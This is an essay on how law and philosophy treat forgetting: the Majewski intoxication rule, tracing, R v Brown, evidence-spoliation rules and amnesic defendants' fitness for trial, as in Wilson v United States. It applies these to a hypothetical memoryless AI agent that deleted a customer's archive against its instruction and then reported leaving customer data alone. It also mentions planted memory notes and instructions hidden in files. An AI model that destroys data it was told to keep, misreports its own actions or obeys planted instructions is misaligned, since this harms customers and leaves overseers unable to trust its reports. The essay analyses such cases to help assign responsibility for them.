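Lawyers have never agreed on how to tell which crimes the *Majewski* rule covers. *Intoxication and Criminal Liability* (1993), a consultation paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, sets out several competing readings of the decision. It also quotes a leading textbook's view that the only way to classify a crime is to look up what the courts have decided. Glanville Williams wrote that *Majewski* was "impossible to reconcile with legal principle", whether or not policy required it. Courts in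 Australia and New Zealand treat drunkenness as one piece of evidence about what the defendant had in mind, and according to the Commission they do not seem to have had a rush of acquittals.

The English rule is less strict on drugs that only sedate people, and it doesn't apply if someone else spiked the defendant's drink. But the Crown Prosecution Service notes that a man who drinks to get the courage to commit a crime can't rely on his drunkenness, even if the crime is one of specific intent.

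### Losing intent and losing memory

Majewski claimed that he had not known what he was doing and that he could not remember it. Drink can cause both conditions, but it often causes only the loss of memory. Heavy drinking can cause a blackout, in which the brain stops storing new memories while the drinker goes on talking, walking and picking fights. A blackout resembles a few hours of H.M.'s amnesia. A man in a blackout may intend every punch he throws, while someone in automatism, a much rarer state, acts without conscious control or intent. The next morning both may truthfully say that they remember nothing, so a jury can learn very little from that statement about what either of them knew at the time.

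The evidence suggests that Majewski acted with intent and later could not remember doing so. The Law Commission notes that he had taken about 20 tablets of Dexedrine, a stimulant, about eight of the barbiturate Nembutal, and probably some barley wine or whisky. He could still do fairly complicated things and apparently recognised that the men he was fighting were police officers. The defence's own medical evidence was that such a mixture was much more likely to cause amnesia than automatism. The Court of Appeal said in another 1975 case that "a drunken intent is nevertheless an intent", so the jury might well have convicted Majewski without any special rule on intoxication.

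A defendant who knew what he was doing and later forgot it is guilty on ordinary principles, however he came to forget. Courts need the *Majewski* rule only for defendants who may not have known what they were doing.

### Tracing and benighting acts

Majewski's trial judge explained to the jury that a man who disables himself with drink and drugs can't then say he isn't responsible, because he put himself in that position. Philosophers call this "tracing", which means holding someone responsible for a later act because of an earlier choice that led to it.

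*On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (Bernecker, 2018) explains why the idea is needed. On the standard view, people are responsible for an act only if they had control over it and were aware of what they were doing. A drunk driver may fail both conditions when he crashes, but he met them when he ordered his fifth drink knowing that he would drive home. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier step a "benighting act", in which a person makes his own knowledge worse, or fails to improve it when he should, and as a result later does wrong without realising it. A doctor who doesn't read a drug's safety warnings, and then prescribes it to a patient whom it harms, has also committed a benighting act.

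Bernecker applies this to forgetting. Suppose two men forget their partners' birthdays. One has never forgotten before, while the other often forgets and knows it. Bernecker thinks the forgetful man is more to blame, because he could have set up a reminder while he still remembered the date. He adds that we should expect more care when more is at stake, and that a precaution good enough for birthdays may be far too little where somebody could die.

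He then describes a case that tracing handles badly. Jill's babysitter cancels, so she takes her baby along to collect her son from school. The errand has never taken more than a few minutes, and she leaves the baby asleep in the car on a very hot day. A dispute about her son's behaviour keeps her at the school for hours, she forgets the baby, and it collapses from the heat. We can blame Jill for leaving the baby in the car or for not setting an alarm, but Bernecker points out that this is different from blaming her for forgetting. Tracing can explain blame for the forgetting only if she had reason to think that her memory was unreliable.

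Some philosophers would ask instead whether a rational person in Jill's place would have remembered. Bernecker objects that nobody can say precisely how much such a person would remember. Others, whom he calls attributionists, blame people for lapses that reveal how little they care about others. This view fits the case of a man who forgets his partner's birthday and feels no need to apologise, but it has trouble with the case of a devoted mother who forgets once. Bernecker leaves open the possibility of using tracing for some lapses and attribution for others.

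He also mentions a man who takes a forgetting pill before doing wrong. Unlike someone who loses his memory through no fault of his own, this man gets no leniency for having forgotten. Blaming him for the act doesn't require tracing, since he was fully aware of it at the time. The pill leaves him unable to give an account of the act afterwards, and he can't complain if people hold that against him too.

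### Harm that nobody could foresee

Tracing is least convincing when the later act was not foreseeable from the earlier choice. Most people who get drunk hurt nobody. If a drinker does something appalling and out of character, it seems unfair to treat his decision to drink as a decision to do it.

The Supreme Court of Canada considered this objection in *R. v. Brown* (2022). According to the Court's summary, Matthew Brown drank alcohol and ate magic mushrooms, which can cause hallucinations, at a party in Calgary in January 2018. He lost his grip on reality, broke into a nearby house and attacked a woman, leaving her with permanent injuries. He then broke into a second house, and the couple who lived there called the police. He had no criminal record or history of mental illness, and he said he remembered nothing.

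Brown pleaded automatism. Section 33.1 of the Criminal Code, passed in 1995, barred that defence to violent crimes if the accused had intoxicated himself. The trial judge held the section unconstitutional and acquitted him, but Alberta's Court of Appeal reversed this and convicted him. In May 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the acquittal. The Court objected that the section allowed a conviction without proof that the accused had acted voluntarily or intended anything, and treated an intention to get intoxicated as a substitute for an intention to commit violence. Mondaq's *What Is Automatism and Can It Justify Violent Criminal Behaviour in Canada* quotes the judgment's view that such a person, though "perhaps blameworthy in some respect", could still be innocent of the offence charged. Brown's loss of memory was not the reason for the acquittal.

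The ruling was narrower than many people feared. CBA National's *Reaffirming mens rea* quotes the Court as saying that intoxication short of automatism is still no defence to violent crimes of general intent, the Canadian counterpart of basic intent. According to Global News, one of the responses the judges suggested to Parliament was a separate offence of dangerous intoxication. Such a law would punish a man for making himself dangerous, without treating the attack as intentional. Germany has long had such an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

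The Parliament of Canada chose a different remedy within six weeks. Under *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (self-induced extreme intoxication)* (2022), a person in Brown's condition still commits the violent offence if he had "departed markedly" from the care that a reasonable person would take with intoxicating substances. The court must consider whether anyone could have foreseen that the substances might cause extreme intoxication and lead him to harm another person, as well as anything he did to avoid the risk. Someone who asked a sober friend to stay with him would therefore have a better case than someone who took an unknown dose alone in a crowd.

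The new section answers the objection well because it keeps tracing but limits it to foreseeable risks. Bernecker's treatment of Jill has a similar limit. But the outcome still depends on how one describes the harm. Hardly anyone at a party could foresee breaking into a particular house and attacking the woman inside, but it is easier to foresee that a person who loses touch with reality might hurt somebody. The Canadian section uses the broad description, which makes convictions easier. Courts applying it also still convict the person of the violent offence itself, although his fault was carelessness about drugs. Lawrence (2024), in *Self-Induced Extreme Intoxication*, also raises the concern that the section may treat accused people differently depending on the symptoms their intoxication happened to produce.

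### When a party destroys evidence

A man who forgets his crime can no longer give his own account of it, which the court could have used as evidence. Courts have separate rules for people who lose evidence they should have kept, but these rules fit records better than memories. In American federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records such as emails and logs.

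The rule applies only if the party should have kept the record because a lawsuit had begun or was to be expected. The party must also have failed to take reasonable steps to keep the record, and it must be impossible to restore or replace it from another source. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order what is needed to cure that harm and no more, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the missing record. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party that lost it, only if that party is found to have meant to deprive its opponent of the information.

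Since the present version came into force in 2015, even gross carelessness has not been enough for those harshest measures. Someone who deletes a log to keep it out of court probably knows that it would hurt him. But if a log is lost because a clerk forgot to renew a storage subscription, the loss is no sign of what it contained.

The *Majewski* rule makes a man guilty of assault even if he didn't know he was committing one. Rule 37(e) determines who should bear the disadvantage of not knowing what happened, but it doesn't make anyone liable for the original harm.

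### Who made the agent forgetful?

The judges and philosophers in this section were not writing about software, so what follows is an inference from their work. At the hosting firm, the agent's lack of memory seems to have had little to do with the deletion. The Monday run had the instruction about customers' data in its context window when it deleted the Hartley archive. It was like a man in a blackout, who has the relevant facts available at the time but no memory of them the next day. (The comparison doesn't help to answer whether a model knows or intends anything.) Tracing is therefore not needed to work out who is to blame for the deletion.

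The position would be different if a summary had dropped the line about customers before the run deleted the archive. An investigator would then have to go back to an earlier choice that somebody other than the agent had made. A programmer wrote the summarising step, and somebody at the firm decided to use that harness on a server full of customers' files.

The same is true of the reset between runs. Majewski took the drugs, hit the landlord and forgot about it, so tracing could only lead back to him. The Monday run made no choice about its memory, because it did not exist before the manager's instruction. The closest human comparison is a man whose drink somebody has spiked. According to the Law Commission, English courts judge such a man on what he actually had in mind while drugged. He is still guilty if he intended the harm, but no one blames him for the drug.

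People who make agents memoryless often have good reasons, unlike people who spike drinks. One reason is privacy, because an agent that kept notes on Mrs Hartley's contracts might repeat them while working for her competitor. Another is cost, because the firm pays each time the harness sends stored text to the model. Memory can also make an agent less safe. If a run saves a mistaken note, or an outsider plants a harmful one, every later run may act on it. Ding and colleagues found that few published systems offer a way to undo the damage.

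Responsibility for the choice can also be divided between the developer of the harness and the firm that uses it. The developer decides what the harness can remember and sets the default, while the firm picks the product and may change the setting. Codex's memory feature is off by default, so a user who never opens the settings page has a forgetful agent both because OpenAI chose that default and because he left it alone. If something goes wrong, each can blame the other, whereas a man who got drunk on his own cannot shift responsibility for his drinking in this way.

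### When the choice would be a fault

A developer or a firm would be at fault for choosing a memoryless design if it could foresee that the lack of memory would cause harm and did too little to prevent it. A memoryless agent can clear old backups reasonably well, since each run can list the folders afresh and read the same instruction. But if a care home uses an agent to remind nurses about medicines, with a separate run for each reminder, an evening run that has no record of the morning dose may tell the nurse to repeat it. This danger is easy to foresee, and because a patient could die, Bernecker's point about stakes implies that the system needs more than one safeguard.

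The foreseeability test that Canada's Parliament wrote after Brown's acquittal would protect a software developer less than a party guest. The guest can't test beforehand what mushrooms will do to him, but a developer can repeatedly test an agent on copies of a real server. Testing can't cover every customer's folders, so some failures will still surprise everyone, and it would be unfair to treat those as though somebody had chosen them. But if a failure appeared in testing or has already happened to a customer, the developer is in the position of the man who knows he forgets birthdays. The legal test also gives weight to precautions. At the hosting firm, the obvious ones are a separate copy of customers' archives and a block on deleting them that doesn't depend on the model.

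A company's motive for making its agents memoryless also matters. If it did so to stop anyone finding out what they had done, it would be acting like the man with the forgetting pill. Having sensible reasons as well would not excuse it.

But erasing an agent's memory hides what happened only if no log survives. Suppose an American hosting firm's system deletes each log after two days, and on Tuesday Mrs Hartley telephones to say that she will sue. The firm must then take reasonable steps to keep Monday's log, which will be deleted on Wednesday unless someone switches off the automatic deletion. If the log is lost, a judge would first ask whether a copy exists elsewhere, perhaps with the model's provider, since OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default. If there is no copy and the loss has damaged Mrs Hartley's case, the judge could let her lawyer tell the jury about the loss. The jury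 could presume that the log was unfavourable to the firm only if the firm had let it be deleted in order to keep it from her.

If the log had disappeared on Monday night, before anyone expected a claim, Rule 37(e) would not apply. Nor would it apply if the firm had never kept a log, because the rule covers the loss of records and doesn't require anyone to create them. Mrs Hartley would have to argue instead that it was careless to let an agent delete files on a customers' server without recording what it did. Her argument would be strong, because the usual reasons for a memoryless design don't justify having no log. The firm can keep a log without feeding it to later runs, so the log adds nothing to the cost of running the model and can't mislead the next run. Privacy is a partial exception, since the log would contain customers' file names and perhaps some of their contents. That is a reason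 to restrict who can read the log and to delete it after some months, but hardly to delete it the same night.

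## Robert Wilson: tried for robberies he could not remember

Unlike Majewski, who took the drugs that clouded his memory of the fight, Robert Wilson lost his memory after his crimes, in a car crash that fractured his skull. Nobody suggested that he had meant to forget. He could follow a trial, but he could not tell his lawyer where he had been on the night of the robberies. American judges had to decide whether he could get a fair trial.

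*Wilson v. United States* (1968), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gives the facts. At about nine in the evening on 2 October 1964, two men with handkerchiefs over their faces robbed Gerald Fells at gunpoint as he walked away from his yellow Mustang, and stole the car. About twenty minutes later, two men held up a pharmacy on Connecticut Avenue and escaped with over $400 and three bottles of a drug. Two officers spotted the Mustang and chased it until it missed a curve and hit a tree. One of the men inside was dead and the other, Wilson, was unconscious. Money, a gun, a bottle of the drug, some of Fells's belongings, and a hat and stocking mask like the robbers' were scattered around the wreck.

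Wilson woke three weeks later with partial paralysis and a slight speech defect. He remembered nothing after the afternoon of the robberies, and almost certainly never would. His mind was otherwise normal. Prosecutors usually contest a claim of amnesia, as they did in the English murder case of Günther Podola, but the government conceded Wilson's.

### Incompetent, then competent

The hospital that examined Wilson in the spring of 1965 found him logical, well oriented and free of mental disorder, but told the court that his amnesia made him incompetent to stand trial. A judge agreed in June and committed him to the hospital, where he stayed for 14 months. According to *United States v. Wilson* (1966), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the hospital then reconsidered and wrote to his lawyer that Wilson could "synthesize an accurate historical picture of what certainly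 must have happened" from what people had told him. Since he was not ill, the hospital saw no reason to keep him.

If a defendant had to remember the crime to be competent, no court could ever try Wilson. No hospital could hold him either, because he was neither insane nor dangerous, so he would go free without anyone deciding whether he had robbed Fells. The trial judge, McGuire, thought this repugnant to the criminal law's purpose of bringing responsible people to trial, though he accepted that the state may not try an incompetent man however badly the public wants it to.

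McGuire ruled that amnesia does not in itself make a defendant incompetent to stand trial, and that it should stop a trial only when the missing memory is crucial to the defence. Wilson had not shown that his lawyer could not get substantially the same information elsewhere, so the case could go ahead. McGuire told the lawyer to make full use of the prosecution's evidence and to come back if that wasn't enough.

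He found support in a 1959 Kansas case, *State v. Severns*. Severns testified at his trial and was convicted. He won a new trial on appeal but by then had lost his memory. The Kansas court held that he was entitled to a fair trial but not a perfect one, and it allowed the second trial because the transcript of the first survived. Severns and his lawyers could read who the witnesses were, what they had said, and what he had said himself while he still remembered.

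Wilson had no such transcript. His lawyer raised the objection again before the trial, but a second judge rejected it, tried him without a jury and convicted him on five counts of assault with a pistol and robbery.

### The *Dusky* test and the six factors

Wilson appealed, and in January 1968 Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote the main opinion for a panel of three. He began with *Dusky v. United States*, the 1960 case in which the Supreme Court set the American test of competence. A defendant must have the "present ability" to discuss his case with his lawyer in a reasonably rational way, and he must have both a factual and a rational understanding of the case against him. Factual understanding means knowing, for example, that the charge is robbery and that a conviction may lead to prison. A man who knows all this but believes that his brother has hired an actor to play the judge lacks rational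 understanding.

It is less clear whether the test requires any memory of the crime. Tysse's law review article *The Right to an "Imperfect" Trial* (2005) points out that Dusky himself denied all memory of the kidnapping he was accused of, though he did not rely on this to avoid trial. The Supreme Court agreed that it was not enough for a defendant to know the time and place and have "some recollection of events", and some scholars conclude from this that memory of the offence is part of the test. The sentence supports them only weakly, because the Court said that some recollection is not sufficient, which doesn't make it necessary.

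The government argued that amnesia could never make a defendant incompetent unless he also had a mental disease or defect. Wright rejected this because the answer would then depend on a diagnosis, when the real issue was what the defendant could do in court. He also refused to treat strong evidence of guilt as enough, because a guilty man is entitled to a fair trial as well. Before a trial, he reasoned, a judge can only predict how amnesia will affect it. So after the trial, and before passing sentence, the judge should make written findings on six matters:

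1. **How far the amnesia affected the defendant's ability to consult and help his lawyer.** Wilson could discuss which witnesses to challenge, but not whether he had been in the pharmacy.
2. **How far it affected his ability to testify.** He could take the stand, but only to say that he remembered nothing.
3. **How far the defence could reconstruct the evidence from other sources.** This covers a possible alibi as well as the crime itself.
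4. **How far the government helped with that reconstruction.** The police and prosecutors hold many of the statements and objects that a forgetful defendant needs.
5. **How strong the prosecution's case was.** The judge should ask most of all whether it rules out every reasonable hypothesis of innocence. If there is a substantial possibility that the defendant could have proved an alibi or another defence with his memory intact, the judge should presume that he would have done so.
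6. **Anything else that bears on whether the trial was fair.**

If the judge then found that the amnesia had made the trial unfair, he would have to set the conviction aside. The government could retry the case, but if it could not correct the unfairness, the judge would dismiss the charges permanently.

The presumption in the fifth factor is the most generous part of the test. Ordinarily, a defendant relying on an alibi has to produce some evidence of it, which an amnesic man may be unable to do even if he is innocent. Wright's rule gives him the benefit of a defence he cannot describe, as long as there is a real chance that it existed.

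### Leventhal and Fahy

Judge Leventhal agreed with Wright's general approach but thought Wilson had already had a fair trial. He saw no significant difference between Wilson and a man so drunk that he "passed out on his feet" and can tell his lawyer nothing about the crime. Courts convict the drunk man if the evidence is clear, and Leventhal thought they could equally convict a man who forgot because he hit a tree ten minutes after the crime.

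Leventhal conceded that Wilson's memory might have helped him. His dead companion could have forced him to take part, or he could have been such a sympathetic witness that a jury would have acquitted him. But such possibilities always exist, and Leventhal thought only reasonable ones should count. If Wilson's lawyer had known of a plausible innocent explanation that only Wilson's memory could confirm, he would surely have told the judge. Leventhal would have upheld the conviction, but he voted to send the case back only because the three judges would otherwise have reached three different results.

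Judge Fahy dissented. He argued that Wilson could not be tried in a way that respected his rights, because Wilson was "mentally absent" from the events in question. Fahy compared this to trying a man *in absentia*, without him in the courtroom. He did not argue that amnesia made Wilson less responsible. He quoted an older case, which explained that courts don't try incompetent people because a defendant may know something that would prove him innocent and that his lawyers can't learn from anyone else. Fahy thought a further hearing could not help, since Wilson would be no more able to assist his lawyer there than he had been at the trial.

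Fahy answered the comparison with drunkenness by arguing that a drinker can expect to forget things, whereas Wilson had no reason to expect to forget three weeks. This is a good reason to make the drinker bear the consequences of forgetting, much as a court may penalise a party that destroys its own records. But it doesn't make the drinker's trial any more accurate, and accuracy was half of Fahy's concern.

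He makes his better point in a footnote. Some drug suspects were not arrested until long after the alleged sale, and an innocent suspect might have no idea what he was doing that day. But he would still know whether he had ever been to the house or sold drugs, so he could say with certainty that the accusation was false. Wilson couldn't rule out the robberies, because for all he knew he had committed them during the hours he couldn't remember.

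The comparison with a trial *in absentia* is still too strong. Wilson could hear the pharmacy employee identify him, notice a mistake about his height or tell his lawyer that he had never owned a hat like the one described, and an absent defendant can do none of these things. Fahy was right that there were other things Wilson could not do, and it is hard to see how any hearing could measure the effect of evidence that nobody has. Wright responded by asking how much room the other evidence left for a defence based on what was missing. It left little in Wilson's case, given the witness from the pharmacy, the stolen car and the robbers' things around the wreck.

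The D.C. Circuit's opinions end with the order to hold that hearing. The later opinions that rely on the case cite its reasoning but do not mention what the trial judge then decided.

### What later courts kept

Courts had long refused to treat forgetting as a bar to trial. McGuire quoted a Scottish judgment of 1946, *Russell v. H.M. Advocate*, in which the judges feared that a contrary rule would come near to "paralyzing the administration of criminal justice". Such a rule would let off most defendants who had been drunk or had hit their heads, and perhaps anyone with a poor memory. Tysse cites research that helps explain the judges' worry, in which almost a third of people accused of violent crimes, and nearly half of accused murderers, claimed some amnesia. He also reports that, as of 2005, no American court had ever found a defendant incompetent because of amnesia alone.

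Courts usually add that an amnesic defendant is no worse off than many competent defendants. A man who was at home asleep can't produce witnesses either, and a man whose only alibi witness has died may lose the evidence that would have cleared him. Tysse thinks courts rely too heavily on such comparisons and on convenience, because under the wording of *Dusky*, whether a defendant can give his lawyer the facts does seem relevant to whether he can consult him.

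The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for several southern states, adopted a more flexible form of Wright's approach in *United States v. Swanson* (1978). Twenty-eight residents of LaGrange, Georgia, had received letters threatening a "FATEL" accident to a family member unless they paid $1,000 a month. Jack Phipps, one of the two men accused, had left finger or palm prints on the letters or envelopes, and in an FBI spelling test he misspelled the same words as the letters' author. He claimed to have forgotten only the telephone calls and the posting of the letters, and to remember the rest of those weeks normally.

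The judges divided the inquiry into two parts. For the defendant, they considered whether he can consult his lawyer and testify about other matters, whether his memory is likely to return if the trial waits, and whether the amnesia is genuine. For the trial, they considered whether others can reconstruct the crime and his movements without him, how strong the case against him is, and whether the prosecution's files could fill the gap. They concluded on both parts that Phipps had received a fair trial. The court declined to require Wright's findings after the verdict, though a judge may reconsider competence at any time.

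One judge, Thomas Gee, thought even this went too far. He saw lost memory as lost evidence, which courts should deal with by giving the defence more access to files or, if the memory was returning, more time. He warned that if courts treated it as a question of competence, defendants with no intention of testifying would routinely claim amnesia.

Courts elsewhere have mostly taken positions between those of Wright and Gee. In 2006 the Seventh Circuit decided *United States v. Andrews*, a case about a bank robbery in Wisconsin. Three years after the robbery, DNA from cigarette butts at the scene matched Rodney Andrews, who said that heroin and alcohol had left him with no memory of where he was in early to mid 2001. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* (2007), a commentary on the case for psychiatrists, sets out the court's five factors, which resemble Wright's but make one important addition,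 whether the amnesia is temporary. But the court refused to require a second finding after the trial and remarked that no other federal circuit had adopted that requirement. It thought judges should be alert to signs of incompetence throughout.

The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Palmer* (2001) also dropped the fixed list. The police had found marijuana in the back of a truck that Dennis Palmer was borrowing from his brother. Just over two weeks after he was charged, a vehicle's transmission fell on his head and he forgot the circumstances of his arrest. The majority held that a judge should look at all the circumstances, and that amnesia is decisive only if it leaves the defendant unable to understand the proceedings or assist in his defence. They thought Palmer could assist, because he had been able to argue that he didn't know the drugs were there and had those two weeks before the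 accident to talk to his lawyer. Two dissenting judges objected that nobody had checked whether he and his lawyer had talked in that time.

The disagreement shows why Wright wanted findings made after the trial. When a court merely says that it has considered all the circumstances, an appeal court may end up guessing at facts that the trial judge could have established by asking the defence lawyer. Wright noted that the lawyer may be an invaluable witness on how the amnesia affected the preparation of the case, if the client agrees to let him speak. A fixed list can make judges go through matters that don't bear on the case in front of them, but here that would have been a small drawback compared with the benefit of an answer about Palmer's fortnight.

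### A record and a conversation

The third factor, reconstruction, depends heavily on what kind of event the defendant has forgotten. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Atkins* (2008), the government charged Reginald Atkins, who had a previous conviction, with possessing guns. The guns had belonged to his late stepfather and were in the house where Atkins lived, which his mother owned. Three officers testified that he had shown them to the garage and said of two rifles something like "Those two are mine", though their wording differed slightly. Before his trial, a lack of oxygen damaged his brain, and he could remember none of these events. The government admitted that its case consisted of his statements to the officers and his physical possession of the rifles.

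The trial judge found Atkins competent but excluded the statements "in the interest of justice", since he could not dispute them. The appeal court reversed the exclusion because no legal rule supported it, and gave no view on whether he was competent. Judge James Dennis agreed, but added that the finding of competence looked wrong to him. Atkins's lawyer could not know how to question the officers, because Atkins, the only other person present at the conversation, had forgotten it. His mother could not help, because she hadn't been there and her account of the events around it differed from the officers'.

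Dennis contrasted this with *United States v. Doke*, an earlier fraud case in which the same court had allowed the trial of a man who claimed memory lapses. The magistrate had thought that if Doke could be tried for complicated frauds, Atkins could certainly be tried for having two rifles. Dennis thought the complexity didn't matter. Doke still had a general sense of how he had run his business, and financial transactions leave paperwork that both sides can check, unlike an unrecorded conversation in a garage.

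Accounts put together by people who weren't there can differ even when there is physical evidence. McGuire wrote that Wilson's car had hit an abutment, and Wright wrote that it had hit a tree. The difference didn't matter to the case, but Wilson, the only living person who had been in the car, couldn't have corrected either of them.

### Canada and *Bharwani*

Canadian courts have also allowed trials of people who cannot remember the offence. *A Review of the Interpretation of the Canadian Test for Fitness to Stand Trial* (2024) describes *R v. Morrissey*, in which a man shot his girlfriend during a police chase, then shot himself in the head and claimed not to remember it. The court found him fit to stand trial because a defendant need not be able to testify about the events. The Court of Appeal agreed but added that a defendant must be able to be present and take part in his trial in a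 meaningful way.

For about thirty years, Canadian assessors relied on a short list of questions drawn from the case *Taylor*, such as what a judge does and what perjury is. Critics thought this set the bar too low for people with delusions. Mohamed Bharwani, who had a long history of mental illness and had killed his roommate, argued that he had been unfit when a jury convicted him of murder. The Supreme Court of Canada decided his case on 25 July 2025. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2025), an accused is fit if he can make decisions about his defence that are based in reality, and communicate them. He must understand the proceedings and their possible consequences, and be able to understand and choose between his options. His choices needn't be in his best interests, but delusions or other symptoms must not overwhelm him when he makes them.

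The court dismissed the appeal by six votes to three, but all nine judges agreed with the reasons on fitness, according to Law360 Canada's *SCC gives its first interpretation of ‘unfit to stand trial’ and capacity*. York University's *Trial Fitness Clarified* (2025) stresses that the majority refused to require the accused's decisions to be objectively sound, a requirement that would have made the test a judgement of the quality of the accused's reasoning.

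Bharwani had psychosis rather than amnesia, so applying the ruling to someone like Wilson requires inference. Wilson would probably be fit to stand trial. He understood the charges and could weigh a guilty plea against a trial using what others had told him, and a decision based on police evidence is based in reality. The new wording would matter more for a brain-injured defendant who fills the gap in his memory with a false story and sincerely believes it. He might answer all the *Taylor* questions correctly and still instruct his lawyer on the basis of events that never happened.

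### Defendants who cannot retain the trial

Wilson could not remember the robberies, but he could remember each day of his trial on the next. Someone like H.M. could discuss a plea with his lawyer in the morning and forget the conversation by lunchtime, and at the end of the afternoon he couldn't say whether a witness had contradicted herself. Wright's six factors mostly concern the crime, but this problem affects the "present ability" that *Dusky* requires, so it could make a defendant incompetent to stand trial even if he remembered the crime perfectly.

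Palmer may have had some of this trouble too. The two dissenting judges in his case described the psychiatrist's report in more detail than the majority did. When the psychiatrist gave him three words, Palmer could repeat them at once but remembered none five minutes later. His attention was poor and his judgement markedly impaired. Asked how he could help his lawyer, he said by "telling him what happened", which he could not do. The psychiatrist still concluded that he would be able to assist, and the trial judge accepted this without making findings of his own.

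A man who forgets three words in a consulting room may still be able to follow a trial, but there is good reason to check, for instance by asking him after an hour of evidence what the witness said. The majority discussed Wilson's forgotten arrest in detail but said much less about his failing memory for new things.

English judges have addressed the problem more directly. In *R v M (John)* (2003), the Court of Appeal approved a trial judge's directions to a jury about a man whose lawyers relied on his poor short-term memory. The judge said the defendant had to understand what witnesses and lawyers said and be able to tell his own lawyers of any comment he wished to make, but did not have to remember it all. The judge observed that few defendants can remember every point by the end of a session, which is why they commonly get pencil and paper. The defendant also did not need to remember the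 events behind the charges in order to give evidence, because he could say that he had no recollection of them.

Under this approach, the court makes up for some of the defendant's memory loss with notes and help from other people. A lawyer or assistant can sit beside him and write down his comments. The judge can allow frequent breaks, shorten the day, and order a transcript so that the lawyer can review each day's evidence with him before the next day's begins. Someone can explain a plea offer to him on three different mornings and ask for his decision each time. If he gives the same answer for the same reasons, the decision is probably his own.

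These measures work best when a decision can be made in one sitting. They help less with a two-day cross-examination, where the prosecutor may accuse him of changing his story and he can't remember the first version. They also don't help a man who can no longer understand the notes he reads, as is usual in advanced dementia. Judges stopped the trial of Félicien Kabuga, a Rwandan accused of genocide, because of his dementia.

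An agent is better placed here than most of these defendants, because within a single run it can keep the whole hearing in its context window, unless a summary replaces the earlier parts. If the hearing lasted several runs, the agent would need the equivalent of a daily transcript, which is trivial to provide.

### The Tuesday run in Wilson's place

Applying the factors to an agent is again an inference. Suppose the hosting firm's manager wants to know whether the Monday run disregarded its instruction when it deleted the Hartley archive, or had an explanation that would excuse the deletion. The table puts the Tuesday run in Wilson's place.

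| Factor | Without Monday's log | With Monday's log |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the defence | It can discuss the accusation but has no facts to offer | It can go through Monday's steps and suggest what to check |
| Testifying | Anything it says about Monday is a guess | It can report what it has read, as any other reader could |
| Reconstruction | The archive is missing, and the server may have its own records | The instruction, the shortfall and the delete command appear in order |
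| Help from the other side | The manager has held back the main evidence | The manager has supplied it, perhaps with gaps |
| Strength of the case | Another program or person may have deleted the archive | The run clearly deleted it, but the reason may be missing |
| Anything else | The run may present an invented story as a memory | Someone may have altered the log |

Without the log, the Tuesday run is in a worse position than Wilson, who knew he had a gap in his memory and told his lawyer so. The run may instead produce a false reason for the deletion, and it would then fail the Canadian test in the same way as the defendant with the sincere false story. Telling the run what it lacks and giving it the log could fix this.

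A complete log makes the agent's case very different from Wilson's. Wilson's lawyer had an eyewitness from the pharmacy, a victim who thought Wilson "closely resembled" one of the robbers, and the contents of a wrecked car, but no record of what Wilson and the dead man had said to each other. If the dead man had put a gun to Wilson's head, nobody would ever know. In the Monday run, everything that reached the model came in as input that the harness could record. The closest parallel to Leventhal's example would be an instruction to delete the archive, hidden by an outsider in one of the files. A complete log would include that instruction at the point where the run read it.

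An engineer can also rerun the model from the moment before the deletion, changing one thing at a time. She can leave out the folder's name, or the figure of ten gigabytes, and see whether the model still deletes the archive. If it keeps the archive whenever the target is six gigabytes lower, she has good evidence that pressure to reach the target played a part. Wilson's lawyers could not repeat the evening without the companion to see whether the companion's presence had made a difference.

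The first two factors are harder to satisfy than they look. Wright wanted the defendant to consult and testify partly because the defendant might know things no one else did. A human housekeeper accused of throwing out Mrs Hartley's papers can say there was another box, or that the office junior told him to throw them out, and the manager can then ask the junior. The Tuesday run has only the log to go on, so its position is closer to that of Wilson's lawyer than to Wilson's own.

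The Phipps case shows what can go wrong when people press for more. Fingerprints tied Phipps to the letters, but it was still unclear whether he had meant the threats. His psychiatrist gave him sodium amytal, a sedative that some doctors used to recover lost memories, and under the drug Phipps recalled discussing the scheme as a joke. The judges were unimpressed, because both psychiatrists agreed that the drug did not guarantee the truth, and the tape gave some indication that his psychiatrist had suggested the joke to him. A manager who asks the Tuesday run whether it mistook the archive for an old backup is making a similar suggestion, and the run is quite likely to say yes.

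This matters because the log leaves a similar question open. It proves that the Monday run deleted the archive, then reported leaving customers' data alone. The report was an honest mistake if the run had taken "hartley-2019" for one of the firm's own old backups, but dishonest if it had identified the archive as a customer's and deleted it anyway. Both descriptions assume that a model can be honest or dishonest, which people dispute. The text the run wrote as it worked, a record somewhat like Severns's testimony in his transcript, may settle the question if it is reliable. But some providers give customers only a summary of the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

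The manager can come closest to calling the Monday run as a witness by resuming it and asking his question there. The answer could draw on original text that the firm's readable log left out. But it would still be new text, written after the deletion in reply to an accusation, so he would need to check it against the steps themselves.

An ordinary court owes a fair trial to the defendant, who may go to prison. It is doubtful that anyone owes fairness to a run, and the Monday run is over in any case. But the accuracy that Wright wanted also protects other people. If the log shows a plain instruction and a reckless deletion, Mrs Hartley's lawyer will look at the firm's choice of agent and the developer's testing. If it shows that somebody at the firm misled the agent, the developer has a good defence. So the firm, which keeps the log, may have an interest in what the log leaves out. Wright's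 fourth factor, how much help the side holding the evidence gave, therefore matters more here than it did for Wilson. Leventhal noted that nobody accused the prosecutors in his case of holding anything back.

The log's usefulness depends on whether the firm records what the agent read as well as what it did. Suppose a colleague had left a text file beside the archive saying that he had copied everything to the new server, and the Monday run read this before deleting. A human housekeeper would mention such a note at once. If the log contains only commands, the manager will see a deletion with no excuse, and the Tuesday run can't tell him that there is a note to look for. Under Wright's presumption, the manager would have to assume that the missing part of the record held an explanation, as long as there was a substantial possibility that it did.

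## Günther Podola and Rudolf Hess: is the forgetting real?

The prosecutors in Wilson's case accepted that he had forgotten the robberies. Günther Podola's prosecutors said he was lying about his memory loss, and a London jury had to decide the question before his murder trial could start. Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, told the court at Nuremberg that he had only pretended to lose his memory, and the prison psychologist didn't believe him.

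### The shot detective

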